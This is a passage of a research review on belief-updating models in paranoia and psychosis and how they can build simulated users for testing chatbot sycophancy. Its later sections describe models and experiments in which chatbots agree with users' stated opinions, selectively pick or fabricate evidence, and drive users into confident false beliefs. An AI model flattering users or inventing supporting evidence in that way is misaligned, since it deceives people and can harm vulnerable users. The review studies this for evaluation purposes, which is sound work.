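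On each trial, participants predicted which of two results a lottery would produce. A pie chart showed the true odds, and a video showed an adviser recommending one of the results. The videos came from an earlier experiment in which real advisers had tried either to help or to deceive another player. Hauke and colleagues told participants truthfully that the adviser knew more than they did but not everything, might have aims of his own, and might change his intentions. The adviser was reliably helpful in the first phase, but his helpfulness kept changing in the second.

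In the model, the participant blends the two sources of information:

blended belief = ζ × trust in the advice + (1 − ζ) × odds on the chart

Here ζ is the weight on the adviser. Suppose the chart gives the recommended result a 40% chance, the participant thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, and ζ is 0.5. The blended belief is then 60%. Someone who chooses consistently will follow the advice on most such trials, and someone who thinks the adviser's intentions keep changing will choose more randomly. A simulated user would benefit from a weight like ζ, because people who consult a chatbot usually have other evidence too.

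When the adviser became unreliable, the controls changed how often they followed the advice. The patients and the high-risk group changed less, and the modelling suggests an explanation other than stubbornness. Hauke and colleagues compared the standard filter with a version in which the volatility belief drifts towards a personal resting point, m3, covering a tenth of the remaining distance on each trial. With an m3 of 2, a belief that starts at 1 would reach 1.1 after one trial and about 1.9 after twenty, even if the adviser did nothing unusual.

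The standard filter explained the controls better and the drifting version explained the patients better, both with a probability above 95%. Some members of the high-risk group resembled the controls and others the patients. The patients' m3 was also higher than the controls', so they apparently came to see the adviser as more and more changeable. A steady adviser and a fickle one look much alike to someone who sees constant change, which would explain why the patients' behaviour differed so little between the two phases.

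A simulated user built on this result could lose much of her trust in an honest chatbot after one wrong answer, or could trust a bad chatbot more than it deserved after one lucky answer.

The comparison of the two models is the strongest part of the study, because simulations confirmed that the method could tell them apart. The other findings are tentative. The higher m3 was no longer significant once Hauke and colleagues corrected for having tested seven parameters (p = 0.14), and its weak correlations with psychotic symptoms and paranoid thoughts were not significant after correction either. The patients were on average 33 years old and the other participants 21. The researchers adjusted for age when they compared behaviour, but in groups this small an adjustment can only partly account for the difference. The study also didn't include a version of the task without an adviser, so the result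 may not be specific to trust.

Other advice studies do not settle the question. Katthagen and colleagues review one in which 29 patients with schizophrenia gave more weight than controls to a social cue, the direction of a face's gaze. In another, 81 people low in paranoia relied less on an adviser when the instructions drew attention to his intentions, but 70 people high in paranoia did not. Patients may therefore listen to other people too much, or fail to notice when they should listen less.

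The task also differs from using a chatbot in two ways that matter for sycophancy. The participant learns after every trial whether the advice was right, while someone who asks a chatbot if his colleagues are plotting against him may never find out. The adviser is also a recording, so he can lie but can't adjust his advice to match what the participant thinks.

### Parameters that do not line up

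The table shows how patients or people high in paranoia differed from their comparison groups. For Freeland and colleagues, it instead shows how each parameter was associated with paranoia after controlling for obsessive-compulsive symptoms and the other parameters.

| Study | μ3(0) | κ | ω2 | ω3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, laboratory | higher | higher | lower (borderline) | no clear difference |
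| Reed and colleagues, online, same design | higher | higher | lower | no clear difference |
| Suthaharan and colleagues, before the pandemic | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Freeland and colleagues, during 2020 | higher (weak evidence) | no link | no link | lower |
| Hauke and colleagues, first-episode patients | no clear difference | lower (not after full correction) | no clear difference | not estimated |

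The upper rows agree partly because they share participants, as the pre-pandemic comparison includes the online players of Reed and colleagues. Independent support comes from a study in Katthagen and colleagues' review, in which 70 patients with schizophrenia had a higher μ3(0) and κ than 64 controls. The most consistent finding is that people with paranoia or psychosis expect too much change, whether this appears in the starting value or in the drift. Studies agree much less about κ, which rises, stays level or falls depending on the study. A tester could reasonably give a simulated user a high volatility belief, but would have little basis for choosing the other values.

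### Quick to switch, hard to convince

Someone high in paranoia leaves a winning deck of cards too soon, yet a person with a persecutory delusion may hold on to the delusion for years whatever the evidence. A single equation for how a simulated user's beliefs change has to allow for both behaviors.

One explanation is that rigidity belongs to a later stage of the illness. Hauke and colleagues expected m3 to be high early in psychosis and low once the person had settled on a delusion that explained the surprises away. They found no sign of the rigid stage, even in patients who were strongly convinced of their delusions. But all the patients were in their first episode, so the study can't rule out that rigidity comes later. Testing that would require following the same people for years.

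Reed and colleagues place the rigidity at a different level of the filter. In their account, paranoid people change their minds quickly about the decks but slowly about how volatile the decks are. A man might accept a chatbot's assurance that his manager is not plotting against him and suspect his neighbour the next day, because he still expects treachery. This fits people who go from one suspect to another better than it fits a delusion about the same neighbour that lasts ten years. The account also relies on ω3, which the studies estimate poorly.

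Katthagen and colleagues suggest that instability and rigidity may be separate traits. Unstable beliefs are typical of patients with schizophrenia as a group, while one study using the beads task (guessing which jar a series of beads comes from) indicates that clinging to early evidence may be linked to delusions in particular. In another study they review, 94 patients tended either to ignore new evidence or to replace their belief completely. The tendency to ignore evidence was related to general cognitive ability, not to the severity of symptoms.

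Card choices may also be a poor guide to what people believe. Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia*, had GPT-4 grade how well 486 players explained their strategy after the game. Among players with a high volatility belief, those who gave well-structured explanations switched less. Because the explanations came after the choices, the study can't show that reflection kept the choices steady, although the title implies it did. But it does show that two people can expect the same amount of change and act on it differently.

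These explanations lead to opposite simulated users. Suppose two users are each 80% sure that a colleague is hostile, and each receives one piece of evidence against it, with κ and ω2 as in the worked trial. The first has a variance of 1 and a volatility belief of 1.5, and her confidence falls to 59%. The second has a variance of 0.1 and a volatility belief of −3, and his confidence falls only to 79%. His rigidity depends on both numbers, since with the same volatility belief but a variance of 1, his confidence would fall to 67%. A simulated user this rigid must therefore already be certain, which the low variance represents, as well as believe that the world is stable. The card games do not show how a delusional person becomes that certain.

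A chatbot could look safe with one of these simulated users and harmful with the other. Suppose it agrees with a user's suspicion for ten turns and then firmly corrects it. If the user is easily moved, the correction undoes most of the damage and the chatbot looks fairly safe. If the user is easy to move at first but hard to move back, the correction comes too late. The reversal-learning data mostly support the easily moved user, but delusions as doctors describe them look more like the beliefs of the user who is hard to move back.

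## Models of how much evidence a person needs and how they weigh it

A man who suspects a colleague of plotting against him has to decide whether he has enough evidence to confront her. Games with changing odds measure how far each surprise moves a belief, but not how much evidence a person wants before acting on it. Psychologists study this second question with a simpler game, in which the right answer never changes.

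### The beads task

In the beads task, an experimenter shows a participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The experimenter then hides the jars, picks one and draws beads from it one at a time. After each bead, the participant either says which jar the beads are coming from or asks for another bead. Psychologists say that someone who answers after only one or two beads is jumping to conclusions.

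A red bead is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to be drawn from the mostly red jar as from the other. Both jars are equally likely at the start, so one red bead gives 85% confidence in the mostly red jar, two give 97%, and three give 99.5%. Answering after two beads is therefore hasty only by a strict standard. With 60:40 jars, two red beads give just 69%, and red beads must outnumber the others by nine to reach 97%.

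Many people without a diagnosis answer early too. In *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015) pooled 22 studies that counted early answers and found that 48% of people with psychosis and 29% of healthy people answered early. Patients also answer early less often when the jars are harder to tell apart. In *The relationship between jumping to conclusions and social cognition in first-episode psychosis*, 30% of 121 patients answered early with 85:15 jars, but only 14% did with 60:40 jars.

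### Three ways to arrive at an early answer

One person might answer early because she doesn't need to be very sure. Her decision threshold is the confidence at which she commits to an answer. If it is 80%, a single bead from an 85:15 jar is enough. At 95% she would need two beads of the same colour, and at 99% she would need three.

Another person might want to be sure but find waiting costly. Suppose a wrong answer costs him $15 and each further bead costs 30 cents. After one bead he has a 15% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of $2.25. If he waits until one colour leads by two, he needs about 1.7 more beads on average and his chance of error falls to 3%. His expected loss, including the cost of the beads, is then about 96 cents, so he should wait. But if boredom or unease makes each bead feel like a loss of $1.10, the total rises to $2.31, and he should answer after the first bead.

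Someone else might choose erratically. If she has a 30% chance of answering after each bead, whatever she has seen, she will answer within two beads 51% of the time.

To distinguish these people, researchers need more than the number of beads drawn. They can change the price of a bead, repeat the game to see how consistent someone is, or ask for a probability at the moment of decision, as Scheunemann, Schilling and colleagues (2025) did in *Psychotic‐Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder*.

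The three explanations would produce quite different simulated users. A user with a low threshold might confront his colleague while admitting that he could be wrong. A user who dislikes waiting would stop asking questions and ignore the chatbot's suggestion to check. An erratic user might do anything at any point, so a safer chatbot would hardly help him.

### Delusions, intelligence and careless answers

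People with psychosis draw fewer beads on average than healthy people. In 33 studies with 1,935 participants, Dudley and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 beads, or about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53). The difference between patients with and without current delusions was only about half as large (0.6 beads, g = −0.29) and came from eight studies. Among patients with delusions, severity was barely related to the number of beads drawn (r of about −0.1).

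Later reviews disagree about how delusions relate to jumping to conclusions, partly because they compare different things. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, compared narrowly defined groups of patients and linked jumping to conclusions to current delusions, not just to the diagnosis. Doherty, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation*, tested whether people who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas were hastier, and found no meaningful relationship in 42 studies with 7,604 participants, most of them from the general population. In the same data, however, patients with current delusions were hastier than the general population. A tester could therefore use haste to distinguish groups of simulated users, but has little reason to make a user hastier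 the more delusional that user is meant to be.

The group difference may also have little to do with psychosis itself. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, gave 817 first-episode patients and 1,294 controls one round of the 60:40 task and a short IQ test. The patients drew 1.4 fewer beads than the controls, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and country. Adjusting for IQ as well reduced the difference to 0.3 beads, which was no longer significant. They estimated that IQ accounts for 79% of the difference.

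That figure does not show that low ability makes people hasty, because the researchers measured both at the same time, and psychosis can itself lower test scores. *Data Gathering Bias*, a smaller study, found that the odds of answering after a single bead were 8.4 times as high in first-episode patients as in controls, and still 5.2 times as high after adjusting for IQ, education, age, sex and cannabis use. Tripoli and colleagues also found that controls with more psychotic-like experiences drew fewer beads regardless of their IQ. General ability probably explains much of the haste in patients, but not every case of haste.

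Some participants also don't pay attention. Moritz, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis*, showed a video version of the task to 801 members of the public. The survey included two check questions with obvious answers, such as whether the participant had ever felt sick. About 24% of people with strong persecutory thoughts failed the check, compared with 2% of people with few such thoughts. The researchers then removed careless participants and compared two matched groups of 49. In the more paranoid group, 65% answered after one or two beads, compared with 43% in the other group, but the average number of beads no longer differed significantly. A tester who fitted a model to the unfiltered data would mistake some of the effect of carelessness for an effect of paranoia.

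### Patients who waited longer

*A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia* (Baker, Konova and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the task designed to avoid many of these problems. This study is the source of the suggestion that delusions go with clinging to early evidence. Its 24 patients and 21 controls started each round with $30, paid 30 cents for each bead and lost $15 for a wrong answer. The session lasted at least half an hour however fast they played, so hurrying saved little time. Before each draw, participants also reported how probable they thought each jar was, so Baker and colleagues could fit their equation to these beliefs separately from the decision to stop.

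The researchers had predicted that if strong prior beliefs biased delusional patients towards one jar, those patients would decide early. Instead, as the jars became harder to tell apart, patients with more severe delusions increased their draws more than other patients did (r = 0.51), and they were more often right with the hardest jars. Patients with few delusions were hastier than the controls, and socioeconomic status largely explained the effect of the diagnosis. These results suggest that haste is related to schizophrenia and its social consequences rather than to delusions, which were associated with caution.

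The fitted equation had one weight for a patient's prior belief and another for the newest bead. Patients with more severe delusions put more weight on the prior belief (r = 0.46), but the weight on new evidence was not significantly related to delusions. Parameter recovery was satisfactory, and neither a dislike of losses nor the perceived cost of drawing explained the result. With only 24 patients, however, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.7.

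Other modelling studies have found different results. Katthagen and colleagues review one that included 79 people with schizophrenia or delusions, in which patients changed their minds more after a bead of the unexpected colour. In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, participants saw two baskets showing which of two lakes a fisherman preferred, then judged which lake a fish came from. Baker and colleagues summarise the result as patients giving too little weight to prior knowledge and too much to what they saw. They suggest that patients may not have properly taken in the baskets, which appeared only briefly. A belief built up over several beads is a different kind of prior, closer to what a user brings to the tenth turn of a conversation.

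### When the facts turn against an explanation

Another task tests more directly whether people give up an explanation that no longer fits. Participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate how plausible several explanations are. In the example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, she might be nervous about an exam, worried about her ill mother or excited about Christmas morning. Participants then learn that Jenny can't wait for morning, which counts against the exam and the illness. A full test has six such stories, each with three statements and four explanations: two lures that seem likely at first, one true explanation and one that is absurd throughout.

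Psychologists say that someone who keeps rating the lures as plausible has a bias against disconfirming evidence. In one scoring method, they average a lure's ratings after the second and third statements and subtract the average from the first rating. Someone who rates the exam explanation 8, then 5, then 2 out of 10 gets a score of 4.5, while ratings of 8, 7 and 7 give a score of 1, a sign of a strong bias.

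McLean and colleagues found eight studies of this bias and linked it, like jumping to conclusions, to current delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports a medium-sized relationship between the severity of delusions and belief inflexibility, a broader category that includes this bias. Belief inflexibility fits the clinical picture of delusions better than jumping to conclusions does.

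Still, not every sample shows the bias. Sheffield, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between cognitive biases, decision-making, and delusions*, found no difference between 42 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 45 controls in how well they took in the later statements. Poor scores had almost no correlation with describing oneself as a hasty decision-maker (0.04) or with the volatility belief from a reversal game (also 0.04). Yet poor scores and a high volatility belief were each associated with paranoia, and together they explained 15% of its variation. A tester simulating a paranoid user therefore can't rely on a single "paranoia" setting to produce all these habits.

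Seeking information is also separate from using it. In *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) found that people prone to unusual beliefs and experiences sought as much information as others did but revised their interpretations less. A simulated user built on this finding might ask the chatbot as many questions as other users do but revise its interpretations less in response to the answers.

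The stories resemble a conversation more than beads do, but plausibility ratings are harder to turn into an equation. The experimenter knows how strong each bead is as evidence, but nobody knows exactly how much Jenny's impatience for the morning should count against the exam explanation. A participant who hardly changes her rating may be rigid, or may reasonably think that some people look forward to getting an exam over with.

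It is also unclear how much personal stakes would change the results. *Active information sampling in health and disease* cites evidence that reasoning biases grow stronger when the material is emotional or about oneself. But among the 121 first-episode patients, 16% jumped to conclusions in an emotional version of the 60:40 task, barely more than the 14% in the neutral version.

### People without a diagnosis

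A simulated healthy user should not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described what he called conservatism, in which people move their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. In his best-known example, a bag contains either 70% red chips or 30% red chips, and eight of twelve chips drawn from it are red. Most people put the chance that the bag is mostly red at 70% to 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 97%.

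Confirmation bias here means giving more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing.

People may also give more weight to good news than to bad. In a 2011 study by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan, participants estimated their own risk of misfortunes such as robbery or serious illness, then learned the average risk. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected. In 2014, Korn and colleagues reported that patients with depression did not show this asymmetry. If so, reassurance from a chatbot would change a depressed user's beliefs less than other people's.

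However, Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can make rational people look optimistic. Consider a woman who puts her own risk at 10% and the average at 20%, and a man who puts his own risk at 50% and the average at 40%. Both learn that the average is 30%. Each was wrong about the average by 10 points, and each had a personal estimate 20 points from the true average. If they keep their reasons for thinking their own risk differs from the average and follow Bayes' rule, her estimate rises by 6 points to 16%, and his falls by 11 points to 39%. He changes his estimate almost twice as much in response to good news as she does in response to bad news, although neither of them is biased.

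Sharot's group replied that the asymmetry survives analyses that allow for such problems. But Jason Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the same method produces an apparent bias even for neutral events, where news is neither good nor bad. The objection also applies to the depression result if depressed and healthy people start from different estimates. A good-news bias probably exists in some settings, but its size is too uncertain to make it a default in simulated users.

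### Grether's rule

Grether's full rule, which he published in 1980, puts a weight α on the old belief as well as the weight β on the evidence, and it can express most of these biases:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β × log(likelihood ratio)

Both weights are 1 in Bayes' rule, and other values describe different habits:

- β below 1 is conservatism. Someone who answers 75% in Edwards's example, instead of 97%, has a β of about 0.3.
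- β above 1 is overreaction to new evidence.
- α below 1 means that earlier beliefs count for too little. When the earlier belief is a known base rate, psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Over a series of messages, it makes recent ones count most.
- α above 1 makes a belief more extreme at each step, even without new evidence.

Baker and colleagues' equation has the same form. A high α can make people slower to change their minds, but its effect depends on the order of the evidence. Take two people with a β of 1 drawing from 60:40 jars, one with an α of 1 and the other with an α of 0.8. If they draw two misleading beads and then three correct ones, the person with the higher α ends up 60% confident in the right jar, and the other person 65%. If all five beads are correct, the person with the higher α ends up 88% confident, and the other person 80%. A user with a high α could therefore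 cling to a mistaken first impression, but could also become convinced faster when a chatbot agrees with them every time.

The equation also gives strange results when a belief does not start at 50%. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are hostile, and spends ten turns discussing recipes, with an update after every turn. With an α of 0.9, his suspicion would rise to 32%, because an α below 1 pulls every belief towards even odds. With an α of 1.1, a user who starts at 80% would reach 97% over the same recipes. This problem does not show up in the beads task because the jars start out equally likely. To avoid it, a simulated user would need to update only on relevant messages, or drift back to a personal starting belief instead of to 50%.

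A single β may not be enough either. Baker and colleagues' best model had a separate β for each mix of beads, because models with one β predicted too little confidence when the evidence was weak. So people may be much less conservative about weak evidence than about strong evidence. Since a chatbot's agreement is usually weak evidence, a β fitted to strong evidence could make a simulated user too hard to persuade.

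If a bias depends on what the evidence favours, the rule needs two values of β, one for welcome and one for unwelcome evidence. Testers then have to define "welcome", because good news doesn't always confirm what a person believes. Praise is good news that confirms the belief of someone who thinks he is a genius, but if someone thinks his neighbours are hostile, a sign that they are friendly is good news that contradicts his belief.

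Suppose he is 80% sure that they are hostile, and then learns something that is four times as likely if they are friendly as if they are hostile. With α at 1 and an unbiased β of 1, his certainty falls to 50%. If confirmation bias halves the weight he gives to evidence against his belief, it falls only to 67%. If a good-news bias raises that weight to 1.5, it falls to 33%. A chatbot that tries to calm him down would therefore have less effect than in the unbiased case if he has confirmation bias, and more if he has a good-news bias.

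Grether's rule describes only what a person believes, so modeling someone who jumps to conclusions also requires a rule for when they act. The last column of the table lists how each bias might appear in a conversation. These are predictions for testers to check against real people, because most of the evidence comes from studies using beads, short stories and estimates of risk rather than conversations.

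| Bias | Equation | Population | Strength of evidence | Predicted behaviour with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping to conclusions | Low threshold, high cost of waiting or random choice | People with psychosis as a group | Good for the group difference, disputed for delusions | Acts on a suspicion after one or two replies |
| Clinging to early evidence | Higher α | Patients with more severe delusions | Weak: one study with 24 patients | Keeps returning to the first explanation |
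| Bias against disconfirming evidence | Lower β for evidence against the belief | People with delusions | Moderate, but absent in some samples | Reads a correction and hardly changes his mind |
| Conservatism | β below 1 | General population | Good for strong evidence, poor for weak evidence | Needs several good arguments to move as far as one should move him |
| Base-rate neglect | α below 1 | General population | Good in laboratory tasks | Forgets how unlikely a plot was to begin with |
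| Confirmation bias | Higher β for evidence that agrees | General population | Good that it occurs, uncertain in size | Accepts agreement and looks for flaws in criticism |
| Good-news bias | Higher β for welcome evidence | General population, reportedly not people with depression | Disputed because of the method | Believes reassurance more readily than a warning |

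## What happens when a belief-updating rule meets a sycophantic chatbot

A belief-updating rule covers only the user's side of a conversation. Predicting where the conversation leads also requires a rule for how the chatbot replies to what the user has just said. Kartik Chandra and colleagues built a simple model with both rules in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, so biased thinking cannot explain any delusional spiraling in the model.

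### Four steps per round

The user wonders about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation the true answer is that they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds and says that they are safe in the other 30%.
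2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Each one favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
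4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5.

The chatbot does not aim to convince her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They cite a study's estimate that π is 50% to 70% for leading chatbots.

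### Ideal users who become sure of a falsehood

The user almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. The rate of spiralling was already significantly higher at a π of 0.1, and it rose to 0.5 at a π of 1, where the chatbot is always sycophantic. Such a chatbot gives the user no information about the world, so she becomes sure of one answer or the other with equal probability, depending on which opinion she states first.

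The steps above also show why she gets stuck:

chance that a reply supports the falsehood = π × belief in the falsehood + (1 − π) × 0.4

Suppose π, the chatbot's level of sycophancy, is 0.5. When the user thinks the falsehood is 50% likely, 45% of replies support it. If a few unlucky replies raise her belief to 60%, she reaches the tipping point, where replies are evenly split. At 90%, 65% of replies support the falsehood, and they push her further into error. The tipping point is lower for more sycophantic chatbots, falling from 90% when π is 0.2 to 50% when π is 1.

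Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said, to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of fabrication. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above 0.

Forcing the sycophantic chatbot to tell the truth helped only partly, because it can still choose whichever of its two headlines the user would prefer. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it finds a true headline that supports her 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked at random. Spirals became rarer, but even at a π of 0.1 they were more common than with an impartial chatbot.

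Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates that rate, π, along with whether the claim is true. If the chatbot agrees with her whichever way she leans, she learns to ignore it. She spiralled much less often, and her rate of spiralling fell again once π reached 0.6, because blatant sycophancy is easy to detect. But the rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. Truthful chatbots misled informed users more often than fabricating ones did, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

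The informed user's risk is small. If chatbots vary in sycophancy as she assumes, probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations on average. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

### Biased users in the same loop

Chandra and colleagues simulated only users who follow Bayes' rule. The calculations below illustrate what happens when users instead follow Grether's rule, which puts a weight α on the old belief and a weight β on the evidence. The values are invented rather than fitted to anyone's data.

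Take a chatbot that supports the falsehood in every reply, and a user who starts at even odds. To pass 99%, her log-odds must rise from 0 to 4.60, the logarithm of 99. Each reply adds β × 0.405, since 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5:

- With a β of 1, she needs 4.60 / 0.405 = 11.3 replies, so she passes 99% at the twelfth.
- With a β of 2, each reply adds 0.81, and she passes at the sixth.
- With a β of 0.5, each reply adds 0.20, and she passes at the 23rd.

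These are net numbers, because a contrary reply cancels a supporting one.

An α below 1 limits how confident she can become. With an α of 0.9 and a β of 1, she loses a tenth of her log-odds at each update and then gains 0.405. Her belief levels off where the loss equals the gain, at log-odds of 4.05, or 98.3%, so she never passes 99%, however long the chatbot agrees with her. With an α of 1.1, she would pass 99% at the eighth reply.

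Whether the user with an α of 0.9 counts as harmed depends on the threshold the tester chooses. He passes 95% confidence after 13 replies, compared with 8 for the ideal user. A tester who counted only the conversations that passed 99% would record him as unharmed, even though someone who is 98% sure that his neighbours are hostile may well act on that belief.

Real chatbots don't agree every time. The table shows how often each user would become 99% sure of the falsehood in Chandra and colleagues' loop, with the fabricating chatbot and no limit on rounds.

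| User | Supporting replies needed | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time | Always sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 23 | 0.01% | 25% | 50% |
| β = 1 (ideal) | 12 | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| β = 2 | 6 | 9% | 35% | 50% |
| α = 0.9, β = 1 | never enough | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising β from 0.5 to 2 makes a spiral about four times as fast, but with the half-sycophantic chatbot it raises the eventual rate of spiraling only from 25% to 35%. A user with a β of 2 is also vulnerable to an honest chatbot, because a short run of misleading evidence is enough to convince her. Sycophancy adds about 26 percentage points to her risk, compared with 30 for the ideal user. A tester therefore has to run every simulated user with an impartial chatbot as well, to avoid blaming the chatbot under test for the user's own overreaction.

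Confirmation bias makes this control even more important. Suppose a user already leans towards the falsehood and gives half weight to evidence against it. An impartial chatbot sends her four replies supporting the falsehood and six supporting the truth. She counts the six as only three, so she moves further towards the falsehood. Confirmation bias can therefore raise the danger by causing a spiral without any sycophancy, whereas an α below 1 lowers it by slowing changes in belief.

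The rule for what the user says matters at least as much. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are hostile. In Chandra and colleagues' loop, he would at first voice this suspicion in only one round out of ten, and the chatbot would agree with his more charitable view in the other nine. Even a chatbot that was always sycophantic would make him 99% sure that they are hostile in fewer than one conversation in 4,000. If he voiced the suspicion in every round, the same chatbot would convince him in 17 rounds. Worried people presumably talk about their worries, so a simulated user who voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly he believes it could make a dangerous chatbot look safe.

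### A number puzzle with a chatbot

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested part of this mechanism on 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in total. The true rule was any three even numbers, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

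The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If a participant guessed "rises by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, and a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Another chatbot used a list of random even numbers and ignored the guess. The default chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
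|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, whose chatbot praised participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

Participants with the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, while participants who saw random sequences found it five times as often. This is good evidence that selected examples can make people surer of a wrong answer. The confirming chatbot resembles the truthful sycophant in the simulation, since its sequences were supposed to fit both the true rule and the participant's guess.

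Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the confirming chatbot's discovery rate was not significantly lower than the disconfirming one's (p = 0.14). More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. This could have distorted the measured fall in confidence, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

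Batista and Griffiths also analysed mathematically what happens when a chatbot generates evidence as if the user's current guess were true and the user treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over many Bayesian users, belief in each possible answer, including the correct one, does not change. But each user grows more confident, and different users end up certain of different answers.

The experiment can't show how belief changes over a long conversation, because participants saw only two new sequences between their first and last ratings. People may also hold beliefs about politics or themselves more firmly than a guess about numbers.

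### People who discount agreement

A larger experiment suggests that most people are less naive than the first simulated user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money and sharing it with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, by random assignment, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chat.

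The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the participants to move further apart. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not reverse it.

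Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some sycophancy and allow for it. Consider a user who knows that half of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic. If she suggests that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot will agree 80% of the time if they are and 70% of the time if they are not. Each agreement therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by only 1.14, and she would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to become more than 99% sure. Disagreement is always sincere, so it still divides her odds by 1.5, and one disagreement outweighs three agreements.

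This does not rule out delusional spirals. An average over 1,500 people is a poor guide to outcomes that affect one person in a thousand, and the participants were making ordinary economic decisions in short chats. Most naive users in Chandra and colleagues' loop would also learn the truth from a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time. But a simulation whose users take every agreement at face value would probably overestimate the risk for typical users.

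People also seem to update less often than the loop assumes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they learned how accurate an AI was at tasks such as checking grammar and planning trips. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes, which resembles a β of 0.5.

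β is an average, so a value of 0.5 could describe someone who always moves half as far as she should, or someone who ignores most messages and sometimes moves a long way. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 67% of 7,200 belief reports from people working with an AI did not change at all after feedback. Reports were more likely to change when the feedback was far from what the person believed. A chatbot that agrees with its user never gives such feedback, so its messages may often have no effect.

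*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where people judged images and then saw an AI's recommendation. They revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a firm belief, and least when it confirmed one or when they had been undecided. Bayes' rule would predict large changes among the undecided. If the pattern carries over to conversation, a rule that gives every agreeing reply the same weight will make simulated users' beliefs strengthen too steadily. However, these studies concern beliefs about images and an AI's accuracy, which matter less to people than beliefs about their own lives, such as whether their colleagues are plotting against them.

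### Chatbot replies as testimony

The loop gives every reply a fixed strength of 1.5, but a real chatbot's replies don't come with a number for their strength. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) treat what a chatbot writes as testimony, meaning information about the world from a source that seems like a social partner. They call the weight that a user gives this testimony its precision. The same statement moves the user's belief further when its precision is higher. Precision corresponds roughly to β in Grether's rule.

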